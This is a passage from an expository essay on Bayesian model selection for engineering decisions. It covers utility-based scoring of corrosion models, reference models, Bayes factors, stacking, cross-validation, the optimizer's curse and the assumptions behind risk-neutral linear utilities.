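A solid model takes about ten seconds to solve once, and a shell model about one. The sampling program takes 32,000 steps, including the initial tuning steps, so solving a solid model at every step would take more than three and a half days. Silionis and Anyfantis solved each finite-element model for a selection of inputs and fitted simple polynomials to the results. When the polynomial replaced the "solid, even" model, the whole sampling run took about 17 seconds.

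They defined three utilities, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Fit.** This is 1 minus a normalised error. A model that does no better than always predicting the average measurement scores 0.
- **Likelihood.** This compares how probable the data are under each posterior sample with how probable they are under the best-fitting parameters and the real amount of measurement noise. A model that excuses poor predictions by assuming very noisy measurements scores lower.
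- **Failure probability.** This compares the model's estimate of the probability that the steel yields (starts to deform permanently) with the estimate of an "oracle", a detailed model built with knowledge of the actual damage. The "solid, scanned" model served as the oracle.

If the oracle's failure probability is $P_o$ and the candidate's is $P_M$, the third utility is

$$1-\frac{\left|\log_{10}P_o-\log_{10}P_M\right|}{\max\left(\left|\log_{10}P_o\right|,\left|\log_{10}P_M\right|\right)}.$$

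The logarithms keep very small probabilities manageable, but they also affect which mistakes count as serious. Suppose the oracle gives a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. A candidate that gives 1 in 100 scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and one that gives 1 in 100 million scores 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. The first overstates the probability by a factor of 100, which might lead to needless repairs. The second understates it by a factor of 10,000, which might lead an owner to leave a weak structure in service. An owner who cared more about the second mistake would need a different utility function.

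The total score is a weighted average of the failure-probability utility and one of the other two utilities. The weights reflect how confident the analyst is in what is known about the damage. An analyst who cannot build an oracle gives the failure-probability utility a weight of zero.

The first task was to estimate the stiffness of the steel from the strain before corrosion began. All five models scored about 0.97 on fit and 0.99 on likelihood. Silionis and Anyfantis remark that the beam formula would be the best choice for this task because it takes the least computation.

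The next task, which weighted likelihood and failure probability equally, was to estimate how much thickness the specimen had lost by the end. The models again had nearly perfect likelihood scores but did considerably worse than the oracle on failure probability. The finite-element models beat the beam formula only modestly, so an engineer with limited computing resources could reasonably still choose the formula. The shell model scored almost the same using the scan as it did assuming even thinning, because its thin plates could not reproduce the concentrated stresses that uneven thinning causes.

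When models tie on likelihood, the likelihood part adds the same amount to every score, so failure probability decides the ranking whatever the weights, unless its own weight is zero. The weights do affect how much extra computing cost a better model can justify. If two models score 0.5 and 0.6 on failure probability, their total scores differ by 0.05 with equal weights and by 0.09 if failure probability has a weight of 0.9. If the better model had an extra computing cost worth 0.07 units of utility, it would lose with equal weights but still win with the 0.9 weight.

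For the last task, Silionis and Anyfantis fitted the models to the strain from minutes 200 to 800 and scored their forecasts for the rest of the test. The choice of corrosion curve had a large effect. The logistic curve levelled off too early because its ceiling had to be estimated from data recorded before corrosion stalled. The exponential curve followed the trend better and scored higher, but its total scores were lower than those in the thickness task, and the five models stayed in much the same order.

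An oracle is hard to obtain outside a laboratory. The researchers needed a scan of the corroded surface after the test, which the owner of a ship in service would rarely have. The oracle is also a model, with a simplified pattern of thinning, so a high score shows agreement with a more detailed calculation, not with an observed failure. Silionis and Anyfantis suggest using records from other corroded structures to supply the missing knowledge.

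Like Kamariotis and Chatzi, they say that the form of the utility function can reflect a decision-maker's risk profile, citing work by Chadha and colleagues. They then take a risk-neutral approach and leave other risk profiles out of scope. So neither study shows whether a more cautious engineer would choose a different model.

### Weighing precision against cost

Both studies discuss cost but leave it out of the score, using it only to break a near-tie or reinforce a choice. Including it requires a common scale, and the simplest is money. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) gives a typical utility for an engineering choice as minus the probability of failure times the cost of a failure, minus the cost of the choice. Suppose a failure would cost 40 million euros. If planning with a beam formula leaves a 0.5% yearly chance of failure and planning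 with a finite-element model leaves 0.3%, the finite-element model is worth 0.2% of 40 million, or 80,000 euros a year. The owner should pay for it if the extra engineering and computing cost less than that.

When an attribute has no price, the decision-maker has to set an exchange rate. Gimenez and colleagues do this for the number of wolves that managers in France may remove in a year. Their utility is a net benefit for each wolf removed, minus a penalty $\alpha$ times the probability that the population falls below a critical size. With $\alpha=100$, a 50% chance of falling below that size lowers utility by 50 units. If each removal has a net benefit of one unit, the managers would accept up to one more percentage point of risk for each extra wolf removed. The data on wolves cannot determine $\alpha$. Gimenez and colleagues use illustrative values and say the real ones should be worked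 out with the managers. Similarly, an engineer choosing between models has to decide how much accuracy an hour of computing is worth.

Subtracting the cost at the end is valid only if the utility of an action does not depend on how the uncertain outcome turns out. Clarkson, Bull and colleagues (2024) state this condition in *Active learning for regression in engineering populations*, a study of when to inspect machine tools. It holds for money when utility is a straight line, but it generally fails for a curve. With square-root utility, a cost of one unit of money reduces utility by 1 if the saving is 1, but by only 0.17 if the saving is 9. A decision-maker with a curved utility should therefore subtract the cost from each sample's saving before converting the result to utility.

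The main cost of a model can also be collecting the data it needs. Hospitals often judge how sick patients are on admission with a statistical model that predicts death within 30 days, which analysts build by looking for the best 10 to 20 of about 100 indicators of sickness. Draper (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory in biostatistics*, calls the usual selection methods "benefit-only" because they ignore that some indicators cost much more to collect than others. Fouskakis, Ntzoufras and Draper (2009), in *Bayesian variable selection using cost-adjusted BIC*, adjust a standard criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, to account for these costs.

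Chatzi's group has applied expected utility to digital twins, which are computer models of a physical object that measurements keep up to date. Twins often rely on reduced-order models, which are faster, simplified versions of large simulations. In *Adaptive Reduced order modeling for engineering decision support* (2025), Vlachas, Kamariotis and Chatzi choose how detailed the simplified model should be by maximising an expected utility that combines its precision with its computing speed. Their measure of precision depends on how much a wrong prediction would affect the engineer's decision. *Utility-Driven Adaptive Model Selection for Digital Twinning* (2025) separates the effects of overestimates and underestimates, which the failure-probability score in the corrosion study did not do. It also repeats the choice as new measurements arrive, so the twin can keep its model, switch to another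 or retrain. If two models have nearly the same score, sampling error alone could make the twin switch back and forth, so a switch should require a lead clearly larger than the standard error.

The same paper describes its aim as finding the fastest model that is accurate enough, which can lead to a different choice from weighing accuracy against running time. If the error must be at most 5%, for example, this aim favors a model with a 4.9% error that takes 60 minutes to run over one with a 1% error that takes 65 minutes. An engineer who values every reduction in error might wait the extra five minutes for the second model.

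*A Value of Information-based assessment of strain-based thickness loss monitoring* (Silionis and Anyfantis, 2025) uses expected utility to estimate how much corrosion monitoring is worth to ship owners, rather than to choose a model. The review *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) discusses switching between models while a digital twin is running. A detailed model may take too long to inform an urgent decision, while a faster one may leave out behaviour that matters for it. For example, a model that takes an hour to run can't help an operator who has ten minutes to decide whether to shut down a machine, however accurate it is.

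## Which beliefs and which data to average over

The port's analysts used model B's own corrosion curves to calculate the savings from using model B. Those curves determine both the repair dates and how much damage the steel suffers in the calculation. A model that underestimates corrosion therefore leads to few repairs and also forecasts little damage from the lack of them.

Suppose repairing a stretch of quay costs €1 million, while leaving it alone costs €5 million if the steel is corroding fast and nothing if it is corroding slowly. A port that plans by a slow-corrosion model leaves the steel alone, and one that plans by a fast-corrosion model repairs it. If the analysts average each model's cost over its own posterior, the slow-corrosion model costs nothing and the fast-corrosion model costs €1 million, so they choose the slow-corrosion model however badly it fits the inspection data.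 But if they think the two models are equally likely to be right, leaving the steel alone costs €2.5 million on average, and the port should repair it.

### One set of beliefs for every model

Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, avoid this problem by separating the forecast from the beliefs used to judge it. Each candidate model's posterior determines its forecast, and the analysts average each forecast's utility over a single reference model, the one that best describes their beliefs about future data.

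If the analysts judge forecasts by squared error, the expected error of candidate $M_k$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}_*(\tilde y)+\big(E_*(\tilde y)-E_k(\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $\tilde y$ is the future measurement, the star marks the reference model's distribution, and $E_k(\tilde y)$ is the candidate's mean forecast. The variance is the same for all candidates, so the best one is the one whose forecast lies nearest to the reference model's mean.

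Suppose the reference model gives a mean thickness loss of 3.0 millimetres with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under this model, a candidate that forecasts 2.8 has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, and one that forecasts 3.4 has 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Under its own posterior, a candidate's expected squared error is its variance. If the 2.8 forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the 3.4 forecast has one of 0.1, these errors are 0.25 and 0.01, so scoring each candidate under its own posterior favours the worse forecast because it is overconfident.

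The vibration and corrosion studies largely avoided this, because they compared each posterior sample with measurements or with an oracle, which is a kind of reference model. But they scored each sample separately and averaged the scores over the model's own posterior, which can also affect the comparison. If half of a model's samples predict a loss of 2 millimetres and half predict 4, and the true loss is 3, the samples have an average squared error of 1, although their average forecast is exactly right. An engineer who will use the average forecast should score that forecast. When the utility is the logarithm of a probability, Vehtari and Ojanen call the sample-by-sample average the Gibbs utility. They point out that it ranks models without identifying which forecast to make.

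Analysts who have a reference model could adopt it. Under the usual scores for probability forecasts, no candidate can have a higher expected score than the reference model, because the expected score is calculated using the reference model's own probabilities. Vehtari and Ojanen see no need to select a model when a rich one passes its checks. A simpler model is preferable only if it needs fewer measurements, runs faster or is easier to explain. Vehtari and Lampinen (2004), in *Model Selection via Predictive Explanatory Power*, therefore look for the simplest model whose forecasts stay close to those of the reference model. The method depends on the quality of the reference model, so if that model wrongly predicts that corrosion stalls after ten years, the method will favour candidates that make the same mistake.

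### Three cases

How analysts can get a reference model depends on what they are willing to assume. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three cases in 1994, and Vehtari and Ojanen organise their survey around them. In the names of these cases, M stands for the list of candidate models.

| Case | Assumption | What the analysts average over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M-closed | The true model is on the list, but nobody knows which it is | All the models on the list, weighted by their posterior probabilities |
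| M-completed | The true model is not on the list, but the analysts can build a richer model that they trust | The richer model |
| M-open | The analysts cannot specify a model that they trust for future data | The data they already have, standing in for future data |

Strictly speaking, the M-closed case rarely occurs outside computer simulations in which the researcher generates the data from one of the candidate models. The port's problem is not M-closed, because neither of its corrosion curves is exactly true. It might be M-completed if the port had a detailed simulation of the chemistry that was too slow for everyday planning but good enough to judge the simpler models by.

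The border between M-completed and M-open is less clear. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) tests its method on data from a model in the same family as the candidates but not among them. The paper acknowledges that this could count as M-completed, but keeps the label M-open because its method never builds a reference model.

### Bayes factors and model averaging

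To average over a list of models, the analysts need the posterior probability of each. They start with a prior probability for each model and compare how well the models predicted the data. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under that model, averaged over the prior for its parameters. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, and

$$\frac{p(M_1\mid y)}{p(M_2\mid y)}=\frac{p(y\mid M_1)}{p(y\mid M_2)}\times\frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}.$$

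*The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes the Bayes factor as the change the data make to the prior odds. If the canal engineers treat their two possible first-year losses as separate models, the five-year reading gives a Bayes factor of 2.3 in favour of the smaller loss, which turns even prior odds into posterior odds of 2.3 to 1.

The Bayes factor can depend heavily on a prior that hardly affects the forecasts. Suppose the data put the exponential curve's rate well inside the range that Silionis and Anyfantis allowed, 0.1 to 1.5, and another analyst spreads the prior evenly from 0.1 to 14.1. The posterior and the forecasts barely change. But nine-tenths of the prior now covers values that the data rule out, so the marginal likelihood falls to a tenth, and so does the Bayes factor in favour of the exponential curve.

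The Bayesian model average is the weighted mixture of all the models' forecasts. It often predicts well even when none of the models is true, but with plenty of data it can put nearly all its weight on one wrong model. Suppose one of two wrong models gives each measurement a probability only 5% higher, on average, than the other does. After 200 measurements the Bayes factor is about 1.05²⁰⁰, or 17,000, so the average is practically the first model's forecast.

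*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) raises this problem for candidate models written by a language model, where there is no reason to expect that any of them is true. It replaces the posterior probabilities with stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast most accurate on measurements left out of the fitting. If one corrosion model always forecasts 1 millimetre too little loss and another always 1 millimetre too much, stacking can give each a weight of a half and forecast the loss correctly. Posterior probabilities would usually favour one of them almost completely, leaving the forecast nearly 1 millimetre out. A port that can run both models can use the combined forecast directly, and one that has to adopt a single model can still use the combination to judge them.

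### Choosing the most probable model

Analysts who use Bayes factors often go on to adopt the single most probable model. As Ramoni pointed out, this maximises expected utility if the utility is 1 for naming the true model and 0 otherwise. The proof takes one line. Write $u(M_k,M_j)$ for the utility of choosing $M_k$ when $M_j$ is true. Then

$$\sum_j u(M_k,M_j)\,p(M_j\mid y)=1\times p(M_k\mid y)+0\times\sum_{j\ne k}p(M_j\mid y)=p(M_k\mid y).$$

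If the models have equal prior probabilities, the winner is also the model with a Bayes factor above 1 against every rival.

This utility ignores what the models imply for the decision. Suppose the port has three models with posterior probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The quay needs no repair under the first model but does under the other two. If the port acts on the most probable model, it leaves the quay alone, although the probability that the quay needs repair is 60%. With the costs above, leaving it alone costs 0.6 × 5 = €3 million on average, and repairing it costs €1 million. At that probability, the port should repair unless neglect would cost less than about 1.7 times as much as the repair. Neglect costs five times as much here, so the port should repair whenever the probability that repair is needed exceeds 20%, even if a no-repair model has a probability of 0.75.

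The 60% depends on how the analysts set up the list of models. Suppose they gave every model the same prior probability, then merged the two repair models because they were so similar. If the merged model gets a prior probability of a half, its posterior probability is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. If it keeps the two models' combined prior of two-thirds, its posterior stays at 60%. The data are the same in both cases, so the analysts have to set the priors by judging how plausible a need for repair was beforehand, not by counting models.

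Other rewards can make sense in research as well as engineering. Karhunen (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Model Choice*, compares nine methods for deciding which variables belong in a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from several others. A researcher gets one payoff for finding a real effect, another for missing it, another for reporting a false one and another for rightly reporting nothing. If a real effect exists with probability $\pi$, and a method finds it with probability $p$ and reports a false effect with probability $q$, the expected utility is

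$$\pi p\,u_{\text{found}}+\pi(1-p)\,u_{\text{missed}}+(1-\pi)q\,u_{\text{false}}+(1-\pi)(1-q)\,u_{\text{nothing}}.$$

For example, let $\pi$ be a half, and let a finding have utility 1 and a miss or a correct silence 0. If a false report has utility −1, a liberal method with $p=0.9$ and $q=0.3$ has an expected utility of 0.30, against 0.275 for a cautious method with $p=0.6$ and $q=0.05$. If a false report has utility −3, the liberal method's expected utility falls to 0 and the cautious method's to 0.225. Karhunen's simulations led to the similar advice that researchers who want to avoid false findings should use a criterion with a heavy penalty for extra variables, or report nothing.

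### Using the same data twice

Underhill and Smith (2016), in *Context-Dependent Score Based Bayesian Information Criteria*, also argue that Bayes factors may be unsuitable when a decision has a specific utility. They prefer to score models with a function that matches the client's utility. Analysts must then choose which data to score the models on, and scoring them on the data used to fit them gives misleading answers.

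Suppose a team has 20 measurements with normal errors of standard deviation 1, and very loose priors. For a linear model that can represent the truth and has $p$ adjustable parameters, the mean squared error averages $1-p/20$ on those measurements and $1+p/20$ on a fresh set taken under the same conditions. With two parameters, these averages are 0.9 and 1.1. With ten, they are 0.5 and 1.5, because the model has fitted more of the noise. The ten-parameter model therefore has the lower average error on the old data but forecasts worse.

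Using the data twice probably does not explain Kamariotis and Chatzi's result, because it usually favors the model with more parameters, and in their test the model with fewer parameters won.

Cross-validation is the standard remedy. In the leave-one-out version, analysts remove one measurement, fit the model to the rest, score its forecast of the removed measurement, and repeat for every measurement. The average score estimates how well the model will do on new data. It slightly understates the model's performance, because each fit uses one measurement fewer than the final model will. With 1,000 measurements this takes 1,000 fits, so analysts often split the data into about ten groups and leave out one group at a time. They can also fit the model once to all the data and reweight its posterior samples for each measurement. Each sample's weight is one divided by the probability it gives that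 measurement, which cancels the measurement's influence on the posterior.

Which data to leave out depends on the forecast the analysts need. If the port leaves out its ten-year inspection and keeps those at five and fifteen years, almost any smooth curve will predict the missing measurement well, so the test gives little evidence about whether corrosion will level off after the last inspection. The port should instead fit its models to the early inspections and score them on the later ones, as Silionis and Anyfantis did for the last part of their 20-hour test.

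Underhill and Smith use a method that takes less computing. They score each model on the data used to fit it, then subtract an estimate of how much this double use of the data inflates the score. They also considered predicting each measurement from the ones before it and adding up the scores, but this penalizes a model for poor early forecasts even if its forecasts improve as its parameters are better estimated. They tested their criterion on data from the British electricity market and recommend it for a first comparison when there are many models or the computing is heavy.

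*The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) warns against reading much into small differences in cross-validated scores, and identifies a way in which a common method of putting confidence limits on those differences fails.

### The optimizer's curse

Even when every model's score is unbiased, the highest score is usually too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out their examples. If three options are all worth zero, and each is estimated with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. With ten options it is 1.54. If ten corrosion models would each save the port €8 million a year, and the errors had a standard deviation of €0.5 million, the best-looking model would seem to save about €8.8 million on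 average.

The proof also covers options of unequal value. The option the analysts choose has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as high as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

The curse weakens as the options move apart, because the analysts then usually pick the right one. The 2006 paper understated how much disappointment remains, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new figures. They apply to three options whose true values are equally spaced, with errors of standard deviation 1:

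| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse is also weaker when the errors are positively correlated. If all the port's models used the same wrong estimate of repair costs, that mistake would raise or lower every score together and would not change which was highest.

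An inflated estimate does no harm if the port has to adopt one of the ten models and only wants the best. It matters when the port compares the chosen model with something other than the ten, such as its present practice or the price of new sensors. If none of the ten models saved anything compared with present practice, the one with the highest estimate would still appear to save about €0.8 million, and the port might pay €0.5 million a year for sensors to use it.

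### When posterior means remove the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and choose by the posterior mean. The port's figure for model B already includes this correction, which lowered the trial's figure from 8.8 million to 8.4 million. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes an article, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, that also addressed the problem with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the options share a prior.

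The remedy works because a posterior mean is the average true value given all the data. The data determine which option wins, so learning that an option won adds nothing to what the analysts already know. Posterior expected utility is the posterior mean of a utility, so it has the same protection, but only if the posterior expresses the analysts' actual beliefs. The slow-corrosion model's zero cost was an average over a posterior conditional on the model being true, so the actual cost would disappoint the port.

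Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove the result for online experiments at Meta, where teams launch the product changes that look best in trials. In 10,000 simulated experiments, the plain estimates for the successful changes were too high on average, while the posterior means were right on average when the prior matched the distribution that generated the true effects. The error returned when the prior had the wrong mean or missed occasional very large effects, and when teams had selected changes on two measures but analysed only one. When very large effects were common enough, the posterior means did worse than the plain estimates.

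A prior that exaggerates the differences between models corrects their trial results too little. Suppose ten models would all save exactly 8.0 million, and each has a trial with an error of 2.83 million, as model B did. The best trial result would average about 12.4 million. The port's prior, with a standard deviation of 2.83 million, moves each result halfway back towards 8.0 million, so the best posterior mean would still average 10.2 million. A prior that is too narrow corrects too much and undervalues models that really are better.

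Ben-Haim objects that the remedy needs probability distributions, and asks "where do you get these pdf's?" Mudd and colleagues estimate theirs from past experiments, and they correct extreme results less than moderate ones in case the prior is too narrow. They tested this on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Estimates corrected with an ordinary shared prior were 12% closer to the repeat results than uncorrected estimates, and those corrected with their method were 21% closer. A port has no such archive and will have to rely on judgement or on other ports' records.

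The data must also be complete. Mudd and colleagues note that if a team tests one change several times and keeps only the successful tests, even a correct prior needs an adjustment for the selection. The same would apply to a port if a supplier ran five trials of a model and reported only the best.

### Comparing many models

Cross-validated scores are estimates too, so the highest one is subject to the same curse and tends to overstate how well its model predicts. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) finds that this bias is negligible with two models and grows with the number of candidates. They simulated 100 measurements and compared a baseline model with others that each added one variable. Only one of the added variables had a real effect. With 100 candidates, the winner's score was unreliable until that variable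 explained about 9% of the variation in the outcome. The chosen model still predicted almost as well as the best available one, so the main error was in its score.

They also give a quick check. If $K$ models are no better than the baseline, the largest apparent lead over it should be about

$$\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{K-0.5}{K}\right)\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the spread of the models' apparent leads, estimated from the better half of them, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. This is 1.6 standard deviations for ten models and 2.6 for a hundred. Analysts should treat a smaller lead as noise. The check takes seconds or minutes, but it assumes the models' errors are independent and roughly normal. McLatchie and Vehtari supply a diagnostic for when the extremes are too wild for it. They also warn that the bias accumulates when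 analysts build a model by adding one variable at a time and pick the best addition at every step.

Using a reference model reduces overfitting in model selection. In the projection method, analysts set a simple model's parameters so that its forecasts match the reference model's, instead of refitting it to the noisy data. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for variable selection* (Piironen, 2014) compared this method with cross-validation and other criteria on scarce data. Methods based on a reference model were the least prone to choosing an overfitted model. However, their estimates of the gap between the chosen model and the reference could still be unreliable, so Piironen recommends checking the chosen model by cross-validation outside the selection process.

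In practice this means putting one cross-validation inside another. The analysts set aside a group of measurements, run the entire search, including any cross-validation within it, on the rest, and score the winner on the group they set aside. They repeat this with each group. *BRIDGE* (2026), which concerns whether to accept an updated model, points out that this estimates the performance of the selection procedure, not of the model the analysts end up using. To estimate that model's performance, they need measurements that played no part in choosing it. A port that had tried a hundred combinations of sensors could keep its latest round of inspections out of the search and use it only to compare the winning model with present practice.

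## What a linear utility assumes

The vibration and corrosion studies both set out to score models for a risk-neutral engineer, whose utility is a straight line. Write the line as $u(x)=a+bx$, where $x$ is the attribute, more of it is better, and $b$ is positive. If a model's attribute $X$ is uncertain, its posterior expected utility is

$$E[u(X)]=E[a+bX]=a+b\,E[X].$$

The score depends only on the posterior mean, so the model with the highest mean is chosen. For the port, model B has the highest mean saving, at 8.4 million euros against 8.0 million for model A. Model B would still be chosen if its standard deviation were 20 million euros instead of 2 million, even though it would then have a 34% chance of leaving the port worse off than its present practice does.

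Utility only has to be linear over the range that the posteriors cover, but this is a strong assumption when the range is wide. Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, mentions a bet that wins a million dollars with probability 0.51 and loses a million with probability 0.49. Its mean is a gain of $20,000, so anyone whose utility is linear over that range would take it. Samuelson remarks that few people could accept such a bet, and that few of those who could accept it would do so.

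### Significance tests and the value of more data

If only the mean counts, the port should adopt model B however uncertain its lead is. Claxton (1999) made this argument about medical treatments in *The irrelevance of inference*. A health service has to use one treatment or another, so it should use the one with the highest mean net benefit (the value of the health gained minus the cost), even if the difference is not statistically significant. The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* takes up the argument and adds that analysts should still report the uncertainty.

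If the port's uncertainties about its two models are independent, the difference between their savings has a mean of 0.4 million and a standard deviation of 2.06 million, which leaves a 42% chance that model A is better. A conventional significance test requires a lead of about two standard deviations, and this lead is a fifth of one. A port that insisted on significance would therefore keep whichever model it already used. If that was model A, it would give up 0.4 million a year on average.

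The spread does matter for deciding whether to collect more data. If the port could learn for certain from a trial which model saves more, it would switch to model A in the 42% of cases where A is better. Averaged over the posterior, this knowledge is worth about 0.64 million a year. If model B's standard deviation were 0.5 million, the same as model A's, the choice would not change, but the knowledge would be worth only 0.13 million a year.

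Claxton's rule needs posterior means because a raw difference between trial results suffers from the optimizer's curse. A significance test gives some crude protection against that, but a suitable prior gives more accurate protection. If the port cannot reverse its decision later, for example because model B requires sensors that it cannot resell, it should compare adopting B now with waiting for the trial, again by their means. The rule does not conflict with the advice that a digital twin should switch models only when one has a clear lead, because that advice concerns simulation error, not uncertainty about the models' parameters.

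Samuelson shows that choosing whichever model is more likely to be the better one can lead to a cycle of preferences. Suppose that, compared with present practice, model A saves 1 million with probability 0.51 and loses 10 million with probability 0.49, while model B loses 1 million with probability 0.51 and saves 10 million with probability 0.49. Model A probably beats present practice, and present practice probably beats model B. But if the two models' results are independent, B beats A with probability 0.74. Ranking by the mean avoids the cycle, because B has a mean gain of 4.4 million and A a mean loss of 4.4 million, which puts B first, present practice second and A last.

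### Linear in what?

Calling a utility linear means little without naming the quantity it is linear in. Suppose one model is known to fail in 1% of uses, and another fails in either 0.1% or 2.2%, which the analysts think are equally likely. They could average the failure rate, its logarithm, or the number of uses per failure.

| Scale | Known model | Uncertain model, on average | Better on this scale |
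| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate | 1% | 1.15% | Known model |
| Logarithm (base 10) of the rate | −2 | −2.33 | Uncertain model |
| Uses per failure | 100 | 523 | Uncertain model |

Each row ranks the models by a mean, which assumes a decision-maker who is risk-neutral about the quantity being averaged. On the logarithmic scale, a reduction in the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% counts as one unit, while an increase from 1% to 2.2% counts as only a third of a unit. A utility that is linear in the logarithm is convex in the failure rate, so a person who is risk-neutral about the logarithm is risk-seeking about the rate.

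The right scale depends on the consequences of the decision. If every failure costs the same, 1,000 uses of the known model lead to 10 failures, and 1,000 uses of the uncertain one lead to 1 or 22, an average of 11.5. The owner's cost is proportional to the number of failures, not its logarithm, so an owner who is risk-neutral about money should average the failure rate and adopt the known model.

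Measures of accuracy raise the same problem. Kamariotis and Chatzi's risk-neutral utility is linear in the normalised error, which is a square root. If one model has a certain error of 0.20 and another has equal chances of 0.10 and 0.28, the second has the lower mean error, 0.19. But the squared errors average 0.040 for the first and 0.044 for the second, so an engineer whose losses grow with the square of the error should prefer the first. Using the squared error would probably not have changed Kamariotis and Chatzi's result, because the order would reverse only if the errors of their winning one-mass model had a standard deviation of at least 0.28, nearly twice their mean.

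### The curve in the corrosion scores

Silionis and Anyfantis say that they follow a risk-neutral approach, which "translates to a linear utility function". Their utilities for likelihood and for failure probability have the same form,

$$1-\frac{|c-r|}{\max(|c|,|r|)}.$$

Here $c$ is the logarithm of the candidate's likelihood or failure probability, and $r$ is the logarithm of the reference value for comparison.

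The formula is linear in the relative gap, but the relative gap is not linear in $c$. Suppose both numbers are negative, as logarithms of probabilities are. If $c$ is smaller in magnitude than $r$, the formula reduces to $|c|/|r|$, which is a straight line. If $c$ is larger in magnitude, it becomes

$$1-\frac{|c|-|r|}{|c|}=\frac{|r|}{|c|}.$$

This ratio falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so it is convex, and below the reference, spreading outcomes around the same mean raises the average score. With a reference of −100, a candidate scores 1 at −100, 0.5 at −200 and 0.33 at −300. Equal chances of −100 and −300 therefore score 0.67 on average, while a certain −200, which has the same mean, scores 0.5.

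For failure probabilities, a candidate on this side makes the steel look safer than it is. Suppose the oracle's probability is 1 in 10,000. A candidate that always gives 1 in a million scores 0.67. A candidate that is equally likely to give the oracle's figure and 1 in 100 million scores 0.75, although half of its posterior understates the danger by a factor of 10,000. A cautious owner would want the opposite ranking. The formula peaks at the reference, so it penalises spread there. If the reference is −100, equal chances of −50 and −150 score 0.58 on average, while a certain −100 scores 1.

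Silionis and Anyfantis state that the formula keeps the likelihood score between 0 and 1, but this is true only if $c$ and $r$ have the same sign. The signs can differ because the likelihood of a continuous measurement is a density, which can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive. If $r$ is 100 and $c$ is −100, the score is 1 − 200/100 = −1.

The score also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the reference is −100, one candidate has equal chances of −100 and −400, and another has −170 for certain. The first candidate scores 0.625 and the second 0.588, so the first ranks higher. If the data are 434 thickness readings, converting them from centimetres to millimetres makes each density ten times smaller and lowers every log-likelihood by about 1,000. The scores become 0.893 and 0.940, so the second candidate ranks higher. A utility linear in the log-likelihood would rank the second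 candidate higher in either unit, because −170 is higher than the first candidate's mean of −250.

Dividing by the fixed number $|r|$ instead of the larger magnitude would make the utility a straight line on each side of the reference. A certain −200 and equal chances of −100 and −300 would then both score 0. Some scores would be negative, but this doesn't matter because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. Raising the negative scores to zero would bring the convexity back, so the equal chances would score 0.5 while the certain −200 would still score 0.

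The printed formula for the fit score also doesn't match its description. Under the description, a model that always predicts the average measurement scores 0. The formula divides the square root of the summed squared errors by the number of measurements times their variance. With 400 measurements and a standard deviation of 2, it gives such a model a utility of 0.975.

All five models scored 0.97 on the first task. The load and the steel's thickness were constant during those measurements, so every model predicts a constant strain and cannot fit the measurements better than their average does. Under the score as described, the models could get at most 0. The reported 0.97 therefore seems to come from the formula as printed, and is not evidence of a good fit.

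The curvature probably had little effect on the stiffness and thickness tasks, where the posteriors were very narrow. It could matter more for the forecasts, where the uncertainty was larger. An engineer who reuses these formulas with less data would be risk-seeking about some errors without choosing to be.

### Small stakes

A common argument for a linear utility, from Bernoulli, is that the mean is nearly the right guide when the stakes are small compared with a person's wealth. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that anyone who denies this must accept absurd conclusions about large stakes.

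Suppose a person with a concave utility of wealth refuses, at any level of wealth, a coin flip that loses $100 or wins $110. Winning raises their utility by at least 110 times the marginal utility (the utility of one more dollar) at their wealth after a win. Losing lowers it by at most 100 times the marginal utility at their wealth after a loss. Since they refuse the flip, the gain in utility is no larger than the loss, so marginal utility after a win is at most 10/11 of marginal utility after a loss, when they would have $210 less.

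Marginal utility thus falls by at least a factor of 10/11 with every further $210 of wealth. The sum 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … is 11, so no gain can be worth more than 11 × 210 = 2,310 dollars at the present marginal utility. Marginal utility also rises by at least a tenth with every $210 lost, so a loss of $1,680, which is eight such steps, is at least as bad as losing 2,401 dollars at the present marginal utility. The person must therefore refuse a coin flip that loses $1,680 or wins a billion dollars. Rabin's sharper bound lowers the loss to $1,000.

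The theorem assumes that the person would refuse the small flip at every level of wealth, and that utility depends on total wealth. Schechter (2006), also titled *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, describes a reply in which James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj argue that the problem disappears if utility depends on income instead. An income-based utility might suit a port manager who must explain each year's result to a board and whose career does not depend on the port's total assets. But the curve would then reflect the manager's preferences, and the port's owners may not want those to decide which model the port uses.

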